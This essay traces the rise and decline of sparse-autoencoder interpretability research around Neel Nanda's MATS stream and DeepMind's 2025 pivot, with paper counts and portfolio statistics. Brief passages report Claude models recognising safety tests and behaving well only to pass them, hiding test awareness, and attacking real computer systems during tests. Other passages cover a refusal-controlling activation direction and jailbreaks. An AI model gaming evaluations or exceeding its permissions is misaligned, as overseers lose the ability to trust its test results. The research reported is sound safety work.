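
a′ = a − u(Mary) + u(Susan)

These edits had the intended effect more than 80% of the time at every stage the researchers tested. They tried to make the same change with the SAEs by adding or removing whichever latents worked best. With an SAE trained on ordinary web text, they often had to change 32 or more latents to get a noticeable effect. That SAE did about as well as one trained on the task with its directions left random.

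That was a poor result for the technique, in a paper posted in May 2024, when enthusiasm was high. Makelov and colleagues had not tuned their SAEs thoroughly, however. In the final version, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) report that some newer designs, including Gated and TopK SAEs, could edit the model about as well as the handmade dictionary when trained on the task itself. They thank MATS for its support. Makelov and Lange were already sceptical testers of methods when they came to SAEs. In November 2023, before the wave, they had posted a critique of a different interpretability method with Nanda and Atticus Geiger.

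Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask joined the stream in summer 2024. Their July post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, asked what a bigger dictionary adds. With six others, they expanded it into a paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. If SAEs were discovering the model's true concepts, a big enough dictionary should contain all of them, each as a single latent.

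They tested this by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction of the activation improves, the latent has added new information, and if it gets worse, the smaller SAE already contained that information, which is now counted twice. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, so small SAEs miss a lot of information.

Large dictionaries have a different problem, which is that a single latent can stand for a combination of concepts. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, an SAE with six latents can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine can have a separate latent for each combination and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second, although "blue square" is not a basic concept. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the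 latent directions of a large SAE. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions. But a language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Leask, Bussmann and Michael Pearce, all MATS fellows, concluded with their colleagues that people should choose a dictionary size to suit the task, and look elsewhere if they want a model's basic concepts.

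Bussmann and Leask also worked on making better SAEs. OpenAI's TopK gives every activation the same number of latents, however simple or complicated the text. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the same average but let the number vary. Take two activations and an average of two latents each:

| | Candidate strengths | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
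| First activation | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Second activation | 2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 2, 0.4 | 2 |

TopK drops a strong latent from the first activation and keeps a weak one in the second, while BatchTopK keeps the four strongest in the whole batch. The trained BatchTopK SAEs averaged 32 latents per activation, but used only one on some activations and more than 80 on others. They copied activations more accurately than TopK SAEs on both models tested. Compared with DeepMind's JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK copied activations more accurately at every setting, but when the copies were fed back into the model, BatchTopK's did less damage to its predictions only at the sparsest setting.

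Bussmann and colleagues thank MATS for facilitating the work. They didn't test whether people found the latents easier to interpret, but researchers still use the method. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes it in its comparisons.

Two more projects came out as posts in December 2024, according to the dates on GreaterWrong, a mirror of several AI safety forums. SAEBench, an Alignment Forum post, presents eight tests for SAEs. Its many authors include several of Nanda's former scholars, but the collaboration was too broad to credit to the stream alone. Matryoshka SAEs, by Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima, Adam Karvonen and Nanda, trains several dictionaries at once, each nested inside the next. The smaller ones have to make a decent copy by themselves, so they keep general concepts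 that a single large dictionary tends to break up. MATS, which lists the project among its alumni's work, reports that the method slightly lowers the quality of the copy.

Most of these projects started from somebody else's method. Kissane and colleagues followed Anthropic's set-up closely and wrote that SAEs were already widely used in the field. BatchTopK modified an OpenAI design. In both cases, the researchers seem to have joined an existing line of research and improved it.

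### Counting Nanda's papers from 2024

Picking out SAE papers makes the stream look more uniform than it was. The dblp list has 16 preprints by Nanda and others that first appeared in 2024. The table below counts a paper as SAE work if its title mentions SAEs, and puts two borderline papers in a separate column. One is on transcoders, which Leask and colleagues describe as a variant of SAEs. The other, *Do I Know This Entity?*, uses SAEs to study how a model recognises familiar names and why it makes things up about unfamiliar ones. A paper counts as DeepMind staff work if all its authors also appear on the Gemma Scope paper.

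| Authors | SAEs in title | Borderline | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind staff only | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Nanda with people outside the team | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| All | 7 | 2 | 7 | 16 |

SAEs therefore account for between 44% and 56% of the total. They are the subject of three of the four staff papers, but only a third to a half of the papers Nanda wrote with outsiders. This suggests that he did not consistently press his team's priorities on everyone he worked with.

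The six other papers with outsiders covered a range of subjects. One was a guide to activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Another, by Nanda's scholar Cody Rushing, was about how language models compensate when researchers disable one of their parts.

The best known is probably *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Andy Arditi and colleagues. Nanda's December 2023 sketch of a refusal project had included SAEs, but Arditi and colleagues made progress without them, using a simpler method. They subtracted the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones, which gave them a direction that controls whether the model refuses. ML Anthology's list of conference and workshop papers, *Nanda, Neel*, shows that they presented the paper at NeurIPS, a major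 machine learning conference, in the same year as the papers on Gated SAEs and transcoders.

The preprints shifted toward SAEs during 2024, which an annual total doesn't show. None of the four from January to March was about SAEs. From April to June, three of the seven had SAEs in the title and a fourth was the transcoder paper. All five from July to December had SAEs in the title or used them. Among the papers with outsiders, the SAE share rose from three of nine in the first half of the year to three of three in the second, counting the borderline cases, though three papers is a very small sample.

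The "outsiders" row is a rough stand-in for the stream. dblp doesn't record where people did their work, and some of the 12 papers may have come from ordinary collaborations with university researchers, so 12 is better read as an upper limit on the number of stream papers in the list. The list also leaves out SAE papers by people around the stream but not by Nanda. Arthur Conmy, for example, co-wrote at least two that year, on steering models and on removing dangerous knowledge from them.

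The count leaves out the canonical-units paper, SAEBench and Matryoshka SAEs, which all grew out of work posted online in 2024 but came out as preprints in early 2025. Adding them would bring the SAE share to between 10 and 12 of 19 papers. A fair correction would also have to add non-SAE projects that never became preprints, such as an interim report from the summer 2024 training programme on how a small model keeps track of the board in the game Othello. Failed projects don't appear in a publication list, and there is no way to know whether SAE projects failed more or less often than the rest.

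### SAE research without Nanda

Many people with no obvious connection to the stream were also publishing on SAEs in 2024. The reference lists of a few papers are enough to find at least eleven pieces of SAE research from that year without Nanda as an author, compared with his seven to nine. One of the eleven, *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), cites three others: a March paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues that used SAEs to trace how a model reaches an answer, a May paper on finding circuits, and an August paper that applied SAEs to text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search engines use to compare documents. *Group-SAE* (2024), from October, reduced the computation needed to train SAEs by sharing them between similar layers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) cites two more from that autumn: Anthropic's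 crosscoders, which look for concepts across several layers at once, and a paper on steering refusals with SAEs. The other four are Anthropic's and OpenAI's large SAEs and two papers from a group at Fudan University in Shanghai.

Eleven is a minimum, because those reference lists were not meant to be complete. A full count would almost certainly make Nanda's share smaller. The groups were also connected. OpenAI's paper cites both Gated SAEs and Makelov and colleagues, and Marks later wrote an SAE paper with Nanda in November.

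The Fudan papers are especially useful for judging what would have happened without the stream. Kissane and colleagues used their SAEs on the Mary and John task and found that GPT-2 Small keeps track of which name is repeated by registering whether that name first came before or after the word "and". When they changed the names and added filler text but kept that relationship, 93% of the effect they were measuring survived. Replacing "and" with "alongside" cut it to 43%. Kissane and colleagues report that the Fudan group also found latents related to "and" in this task, and that another researcher, Keith Wynroe, had independently made related observations. The stream's version wasn't redundant, because it included tests that ruled out other explanations. But all three made similar findings within a few months, which suggests that somebody would have made the discovery without Nanda's scholars.

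### Joining the wave and enlarging it

The strongest version of the charge is wrong, because neither Nanda's stream nor his DeepMind team started the SAE wave. Both took up the subject after Cunningham and colleagues and Anthropic had published on it, and both borrowed heavily from other groups.

The stream probably made the sparse autoencoder wave bigger, since at least some of its scholars' work helped other researchers in the area. Nanda proposed the attention project himself. Kissane and colleagues note that DeepMind's work on Gated SAEs built on an early draft of theirs. Joseph Bloom's SAE Lens made it easier for other people to do this kind of research.

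The shift in the second half of 2024 is harder to interpret. Bussmann and Leask were choosing projects soon after Nanda's team had announced that SAEs were its main goal, but also just after Anthropic had applied the technique to Claude and at about the time OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. An ambitious newcomer could easily have picked SAEs that summer with a different mentor or none. Nanda's influence and the labs' work would each explain the same papers in the same months, so counting more papers wouldn't distinguish between them.

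Records of who proposed each project would help more. Kissane and colleagues recorded that Nanda, their mentor, proposed theirs. If scholars usually brought SAE ideas to him, his stream mostly reflected what newcomers already wanted to do. His priorities mattered more if he usually suggested the ideas, though the scholars might have worked on SAEs under another mentor anyway. On the available evidence, he clearly steered one SAE project, and his outside collaborators devoted at least as much of their published work that year to other subjects as to SAEs. In December he gave an invited talk at NeurIPS, *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), on how well the technique had worked and what was wrong with it.

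## Why DeepMind's team stopped prioritising SAEs, and who followed

By the end of 2024 researchers had developed many ways to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) but had few ways to tell whether they were useful. They could measure how faithfully an SAE reproduced activations and how few latents it needed, but they had no list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with. So Nanda's team at DeepMind tried SAEs on a downstream task, one that people can define and score without mentioning interpretability. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already make some easier task possible. Smith, Rajamanoharan and six colleagues, including Nanda, posted the results in March 2025.

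### The test on harmful prompts

The task was to decide from a model's activations whether a user wanted something harmful. A harmful prompt was still labelled harmful if it included a successful jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's refusals). The team used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

The baseline was a linear probe, which gives every number in the activation x a learned weight and adds up the results:

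s = w·x + b

A high s means "harmful". Researchers call this probe dense, because it can use all the numbers at once. An SAE probe has the same form but works on the strengths of a few chosen latents:

s = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ + b

The team tried values of k from 1 to 50.

The team hoped the SAE probe would beat a dense linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Any training set contains accidental patterns, and a dense probe has thousands of weights that can fit them. A probe limited to a few latents, for concepts like danger or violence, seemed more likely to pick up the real signal. The team didn't expect the SAE probe to win on familiar prompts, because a linear probe learns directly from labelled examples, while an SAE is trained without labels.

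Smith and colleagues therefore trained on one mixture of prompts and tested on another. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and the team used another 1,014 similar examples for validation. The 3,850 "out-of-distribution" test examples came from other datasets. Four jailbreaks appeared in training and two different ones in the test. The team also put alarming text inside innocent requests, which a probe that only detected alarming words would misclassify. In training, the user might ask how many words the text contained, and in the test, might ask the model to repeat it in capitals.

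They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One latent | Much worse, and unable to fit the training set | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

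The team had predicted the opposite. They expected the linear probe to be the one that learned spurious correlations, but it generalised almost perfectly.

The SAEs might have been at a disadvantage because the team had trained them on ordinary text rather than conversations. So the team trained new ones from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both methods helped by about the same amount, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

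Some of the gap seems to have come from information that the SAE failed to copy. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's copy of each activation instead of the original, the probe's score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. The missing information evidently mattered most for unfamiliar prompts, where SAEs were supposed to have their advantage.

The SAEs helped the researchers clean the data before the final comparison with the linear probe. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed this and other accidental differences, which presumably helped the linear probe too. The comparison is therefore slightly unfair to SAEs, though Smith and colleagues thought they could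 have found the problems another way given more time.

### Other evidence the team used

Smith and colleagues called their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own" and suggested several explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Or the model may contain the right concepts, and these SAEs may have missed them. An SAE might also represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones, so a sparse probe would be no more likely to pick the real ones. The team was left unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have outperformed the other methods.

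Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had published a broader test a month earlier, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They tried SAE probes in four conditions that make ordinary probes hard to train: few labelled examples, one label much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differs from the training data. Like the DeepMind team, they expected readable latents to help when the labels were a poor guide.

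With enough datasets, almost any method will come first on one of them. In the paper's table of individual results, scores range from 0.551 to 0.856 on one dataset and from 0.968 to 0.986 on another, and different methods come first. So Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAEs to the standard methods would help. They compared ensembles, which combine several methods, with and without SAEs. SAEs occasionally won on a single dataset, but no ensemble that included them consistently beat the ensembles without them.

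SAEs had also seemed good at finding accidental patterns, spotting bad datasets and training probes that read a whole passage. In each case, Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods. For example, they could find an accidental pattern by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe. One SAE latent identified grammatical sentences about as accurately as a well-known dataset's official labels, but mainly because those labels contain many mistakes.

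MATS lists Joshua Engels as its fellow on this paper, and Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan are two of the other four authors. Smith and colleagues describe the parallel studies as external work in their post, but Nanda and Rajamanoharan also signed that post, so the paper was hardly an outside opinion. A MATS scholar therefore helped produce some of the main evidence against the technique that the stream had spent much of 2024 working on.

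The team also cited two negative studies, by Farrell and colleagues on removing knowledge from a model and by Wu and colleagues on steering a model's behaviour. Apollo Research had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. An Anthropic group led by Trenton Bricken found that SAEs had a small advantage at detecting prompts about misusing biology when the classifier used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. The DeepMind team tried that too and gained little, perhaps because Gemma gathers information about harmfulness at the end of the user's message, where a probe can easily find it.

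The team considered the few clear successes niche. One involved recognising regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, which are simple enough that an SAE can easily dedicate a latent to them. The team did not think any single failure mattered much, but it thought good uses should have been easier to find if SAEs really were a big advance.

### What the team decided

The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research aimed at understanding and improving SAEs themselves, but would keep using SAEs as a tool. Smith and colleagues also speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs ("somewhat", in the longer version), because the large investment had made most sense when it seemed that SAEs might transform the rest of interpretability.

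DeepMind's team did not tell other researchers to stop working on SAEs. It wanted fewer papers on improving the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, and more on why SAEs fail and whether anyone can fix them. It cited Matryoshka SAEs, which several people around Nanda's stream had developed, as an encouraging sign. The team itself planned to study what changes between two versions of a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason in writing before they answer.

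### Objections to the experiment and the decision

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had used SAEs to trace how models reach their answers, thought the DeepMind team's experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought this was worth knowing but was not really a claim about SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, with nothing missing, a probe on a few latents might still generalise no better than a dense one. He was also disappointed by researchers' judgement about which tasks interpretability had a realistic chance of helping with.

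Nanda answered that several things had changed his mind: this experiment, failures elsewhere, the faults that researchers kept finding in SAEs, and the shortage of convincing successes. His team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved. He would have been happy if the SAE probe had come close to the linear probe, but such a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

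A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post raised a related objection, that an SAE's latents contain less information than the activations they come from, so a sparse probe starts at a disadvantage. The model might also represent harm slightly differently from people. An SAE that found the model's version could then do badly on a test written by people, even though that version is the one that explains the model's behaviour. The commenter suggested testing whether the probes could predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse. That seems a fairer test of whether a latent describes the model, though a company that wants to block harmful requests will care more about the team's test.

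Marks thought some of the evidence should make people doubt interpretability in general. He argued that using a linear probe only as a classifier, without examining the direction it has learned, isn't really interpretability, so if such a probe beats an SAE, interpretability is less necessary than people thought. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, largely agreed. He had already moved from mechanistic interpretability towards evaluations and other uses of a model's activations.

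Marks mainly wanted to use interpretability to correct models when nobody has the data to do it otherwise. His example was a classifier that guesses people's occupations from short biographies and relies on their gender. Researchers may know about the problem but have no examples that separate gender from occupation. With SAEs, they can find the latents related to gender and switch them off. Somebody later got good results by deleting gendered words, and Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, though he still believed that harder versions existed.

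Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability researcher, complained of an overcorrection in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. People were now telling him that SAEs didn't work, implying that he should do something else. SAEs had not helped his own research, and he said they explain only about 80% of the variation in activations. But he thought that breaking activations into concepts was the only way to fully understand language models, and that better engineering could improve SAEs.

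His account of the boom is close to the criticism of Nanda's stream. He attributes a lot of the popularity of SAEs to "Neel Nanda's charisma and sheer amount of excitable young people he was mentoring". This is one informed person's impression, and he says he wasn't following the excitement at its peak in 2024. He also mentions Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration in which Anthropic amplified one latent until its model constantly talked about the Golden Gate Bridge. He describes DeepMind's post as the turning point, but remembers it as saying that the team was switching from SAEs to probes. If other people remembered it that way too, they took a stronger message from the post than the team had written.

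Peng, Movva and colleagues offered a way to reconcile the two sides in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. They argue that SAEs may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts but are especially good for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. The question-mark latent was a discovery of this kind. Harmful intent is a known concept, and anyone who can name a concept can usually collect examples of it and train a probe.

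Nanda had said something similar to Marks in 2025. He thought most of the good applications of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses. He leaned towards making discovery the central focus of the field but could see good arguments against it. Marks guessed that only about 35% of the value of interpretability lay in finding unexpected problems. By this point they agreed on most of the facts about SAEs but disagreed about what interpretability is for.

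### How Nanda changed his mind

Nanda dated his doubts to mid-2024 in a biography he wrote later, but an exchange from that year fits his account. Lucius Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them usually damaged a model so badly that it predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought the way papers reported the damage obscured it, because they gave the change in prediction error on an ordinary scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, since getting from 2.0 down to 1.5 takes far more computing power than getting from 5.0 down to 4.5.

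Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's SAE paper, basically agreed. He proposed also judging SAEs by whether researchers could explain exactly when each latent is active. Nanda thought Bushnaq's point seemed true but found the conversion to computing power hard. He said researchers didn't know how to evaluate SAEs, and he guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their errors.

Yet all five of Nanda's preprints from the second half of 2024 used SAEs, partly because a paper appears months after its authors choose the topic. He could also doubt that anyone would ever reverse-engineer a whole model and still think SAEs were a good tool for smaller jobs. The March 2025 experiment tested whether they were useful for such jobs, three months after his NeurIPS talk on what was right and wrong with SAEs.

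The wider change came on 1 December 2025 with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda and his seven co-authors, who by then included Engels, wrote that their team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. The team would instead try the simplest methods first and check its progress on "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

The DeepMind team criticised its own work from 2024. They had measured progress by how well SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, and admitted that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they had learned little about whether SAEs could do what they hoped. They thought they would have learned much faster by testing SAEs on tasks. They named Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who two years earlier had urged Nanda to test for usefulness, among the people whose arguments had influenced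 them.

The next day, Nanda gave a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and opened with a case from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in its activations associated with that awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. SAEs gave no better results than this simple method, although one hope for them was that they would find cleaner directions.

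Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One objected that people who always ask how their research will be useful are less likely to make fundamental discoveries, which often start from curiosity. Nanda and his co-authors had anticipated this objection and granted that it might be true. They wanted part of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven research, but expected it to attract more people than its value justified, because researchers enjoy it.

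Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, gives a different defence of the ambitious goal in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He thinks the field turned to SAEs because it misread its early evidence and concluded that individual neurons mixed too many unrelated concepts to be interpreted. He attributes much of the mixing in one famous image model to its design, and reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report promising results for language models, finding that their neurons are usually inactive, can be described concisely and behave predictably.

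If Cammarata is right, the field gave up on full understanding too soon, but he also wants researchers to study neurons directly rather than train SAEs. Tom McGrath, one of his co-authors on the companion paper, had disputed DeepMind's decision in the same online exchange as Marks. McGrath said then that he cared about the goal, not the details of the method. He defended unsupervised learning, which works without labels, as the only way to learn something new from a model.

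### SAEs in 2026, and Anthropic's change of direction

DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025. This is consistent with the March announcement, since training SAEs for other people to use is different from trying to improve the technique. Young researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme were still working on the technique in June 2026, when they called SAEs a valuable tool in an informal update and described a version that averages over each turn of a conversation.

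SAEs also have a successor of sorts, which represents an activation as a paragraph of text instead of a few latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a system in which one copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Anthropic used the system before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Subhash Kantamneni, the first author of the most thorough study against SAE probes, helped lead the work after moving to Anthropic.

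Anthropic's interpretability team then changed its priorities too. It had mainly aimed to understand completely how a model works, by breaking it into readable parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that over the previous year the team had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Understanding a model completely had proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text were working well enough for Anthropic to base monitors on them, though not well enough to be its main line of defence.

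This resembles DeepMind's pragmatic turn a year earlier, but the DeepMind team started from disappointment with SAEs, while Lindsey puts more weight on new demand for interpretability. Claude models had attacked real computer systems during tests, and researchers needed to find out why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on reading what they write.

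There is little evidence that Anthropic followed Nanda. Lindsey's team had provided Nanda's main example of pragmatic work, and Lindsey had commented on a draft of *A Pragmatic Vision*. According to Garriga-Alonso, Lee Sharkey's group abandoned SAEs for theoretical reasons and began breaking up a model's weights instead of its activations. People left for different reasons and went in different directions, which suggests they were not all copying Nanda.

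### Did the stream correct itself?

A favourable reading is that the stream worked as a research group should. Its members took up a promising method, tested it, published the negative results and moved on. Engels's part in the Kantamneni study is the best evidence for this. Before that, Makelov and Lange's work on editing a model and Bussmann and Leask's on dictionary size had exposed weaknesses in SAEs. Nanda put his name to these results, which a mentor protecting a favourite idea might not have done.

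But the correction was slow. DeepMind's team kept prioritising SAEs for ten months after the editing result appeared in May 2024, which was defensible because better designs were appearing every few months. Still, if the people closest to Nanda had produced the warning signs by then, a group that trusted his judgement less might have acted on them sooner.

A less favourable reading is that scholars followed Nanda from SAE research to pragmatic research as his views changed. His instructions to applicants changed too. In the 2026 description on the stream's MATS page, he starts from what stands in the way of a good outcome when AI reaches human level, and asks for problems that researchers can study on today's models. He welcomes simple methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Vision*, Nanda and his co-authors also called on other researchers to join them. Engels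 went from MATS scholar to co-author of the new programme in less than a year.

Both readings fit much of the record. The scholars clearly helped change what the group believed about SAEs, but the choice of what to do next seems to have come mainly from Nanda and his DeepMind colleagues. The new approach at least allows a wider range of methods. A newcomer who accepts it can use probes, prompts or an SAE, but has to compare the result with something simpler, so researchers should notice a weak method earlier than they did in 2024. Someone whose idea can't be tested on current models has much less encouragement under this approach, and would now find similar priorities at Anthropic.

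## Whether the range of research directions shrank

If Nanda's stream narrowed the field, other research directions should have lost people or failed to start. MATS's portfolio is the best running record of what newcomers to AI safety worked on. Among the rounds with available figures, interpretability's share of the portfolio peaked in winter 2023-24, before most of the stream's SAE papers appeared.

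### MATS's portfolio from 2023 to 2026

MATS counted different things at different times. For summer 2023, Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) sorted final projects into areas, and one project could fall into several. In the comments under their account, Ryan Kidd gave a breakdown of scholars for the next winter. *MATS mentor selection* counts scholars by their mentor's track. After that, the best figures are for the posters scholars presented at the end of the programme, which MATS (2025) and MATS (2026) group by track. The figure for summer 2026 comes from MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026), part of the unsigned analysis of application data. That figure leaves out Nanda's stream and everything outside empirical research.

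| Round | What the figure counts | Interpretability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Projects, mechanistic interpretability only | about 12 of 60, if projects match scholars | 20% |
| Winter 2023-24 | Scholars | about 28 of 63 | 44% |
| Winter 2024-25 | Scholars | 18 of 77 | 23% |
| Summer 2025 | Posters | 11 of 71 | 15% |
| Winter 2026 | Posters | 17 of 54 | 31% |
| Summer 2026 | Empirical streams, without Nanda's | 8 of 34 | 24% |

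The first two rows exaggerate the early rise because the second row includes every kind of interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability alone featured in 37% of that winter's talks.

The fall to 23% a year later largely reflected which research MATS wanted to support, and isn't evidence that researchers had lost interest in interpretability. Twenty-four interpretability researchers applied to be mentors for winter 2024-25, more than in any other track, and MATS accepted seven (29%). It accepted 57% of applicants in evaluations and 61% in oversight and control, which covers ways to supervise AI systems and limit the harm an untrustworthy one could do.

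By winter 2026 interpretability was the largest category again. Nanda's stream was too small to account for this, since about eight people working in pairs would produce about four of the 17 posters. Applicants were also still interested in interpretability. For summer 2026, 604 people applied to at least one of the eight interpretability streams outside Nanda's, almost as many as the 627 who applied to the 13 streams in control and oversight.

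The series has no breakdown by area for summer 2024, at the height of the SAE wave, because MATS gives only totals for that round, about 90 scholars and 40 mentors. Later rounds will also be hard to add, because MATS no longer has a separate interpretability track and puts most such work under "Empirical".

MATS is also only one programme. In the thread under Rocket and colleagues' account, Akash noted that two-thirds of the fellows in another programme, the ERA fellowship, would be working on governance or technical governance. Kidd replied that several other fellowships were already making good use of the available governance mentors. Newcomers could therefore be spread more evenly across AI safety as a whole, even if MATS tilted heavily towards interpretability.

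### Putting a number on the spread

Interpretability's share ignores how evenly MATS divided everyone else. Ecologists and economists often handle this with an effective number, which converts an uneven set of shares into the number of equal groups that would be just as concentrated:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Each p is one area's share of the scholars. Five equal areas give N = 5. If one area has 90% of the scholars and the other four have 2.5% each, N is about 1.2.

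Kidd's breakdown for winter 2023-24 was 44% interpretability, 18% evaluations and demonstrations, 17% oversight and control, 8% agent foundations and 3% formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended. The sum of squares is

0.44² + 0.18² + 0.17² + 0.08² + 0.03² = 0.262

and 1/0.262 is 3.8. These shares add up to only 90%, however. Treating the other 10% as a single area adds 0.01 to the sum and brings N down to 3.7. Some of those scholars probably did belong to another area, because the cohort had mentors in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems could avoid conflict with each other, and that fits none of Kidd's categories. If the missing scholars were instead spread like the rest, N would be 3.1.

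For winter 2024-25 the five tracks had 24, 18, 17, 10 and 8 scholars, so

N = 77² / (24² + 18² + 17² + 10² + 8²) = 5,929 / 1,353 = 4.4

The same calculation on posters gives 5.2 for summer 2025 and 4.8 for winter 2026. Part of that increase comes from MATS listing security as a separate category by 2025. If security posters are counted with governance, the results are 4.6 and 4.3. On that basis, the spread has been roughly flat since winter 2024-25 and wider than in winter 2023-24.

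These comparisons are inexact because some figures count posters and others count scholars. MATS's 2024-25 "agency" track also combined agent foundations, cooperative AI, value learning and a theory of how learned values form, and splitting it up would raise N. Still, the figures would have to be badly misleading to hide a steady narrowing across AI safety after 2024.

However, counts by category can hide a narrowing within a category, because eighteen interpretability scholars count the same whether they all train SAEs or each work on something different.

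### Nanda's share of a smaller group

About 28 scholars worked on interpretability in winter 2023-24, and Nanda mentored ten of them. In summer 2025, 16 scholars had their names on the 11 interpretability posters, and Nanda mentored eight of those scholars. So his group shrank slightly, while the number of interpretability scholars outside it fell from about 18 to eight. Two of the eight outside his group worked under Arthur Conmy, Nanda's former scholar and DeepMind colleague.

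As MATS cut back on interpretability, most of the lost places were other mentors', and Nanda's stream grew from about a third of the interpretability scholars to half. This shift is better evidence that one mentor narrowed the field than anything in the totals. The track labels make it look somewhat bigger than it was, because at least four scholars whose projects involved probing, steering or monitoring a model's internals presented under oversight or evaluations. Counting them as interpretability scholars would bring Nanda's share down to 40%.

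But his eight scholars worked in pairs on four different topics. One pair looked for the sentences in a model's written reasoning that most affect its answer. Another studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. A third tried to suppress a model's awareness that it was being tested. Only Lily Sun and Nick Jiang used SAEs, and of the 11 posters, only theirs was about SAEs. They used them to analyse text by comparing datasets, finding unexpected correlations, and grouping and searching documents.

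If anything, the popular subject that summer was chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Six of the 71 posters were about whether people can understand or trust this reasoning, and their authors had six different mentors, including Nanda. By the following winter, several interpretability teams were working on the subject, according to MATS. Newcomers can evidently converge on a topic without sharing a mentor, particularly when new models make it urgent. This weakens any argument that similar projects in 2024 show Nanda's influence.

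### Other ways to do interpretability

A newcomer in winter 2023-24 who wanted to do interpretability had several alternatives to Nanda. Alex Turner worked on steering models by editing their activations. Andy Zou had led research on reading and controlling high-level concepts such as honesty. Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet were developing what they call developmental interpretability. Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Lee Sharkey were also mentors. Rocket and colleagues list concept-based interpretability among the cohort's ten agendas.

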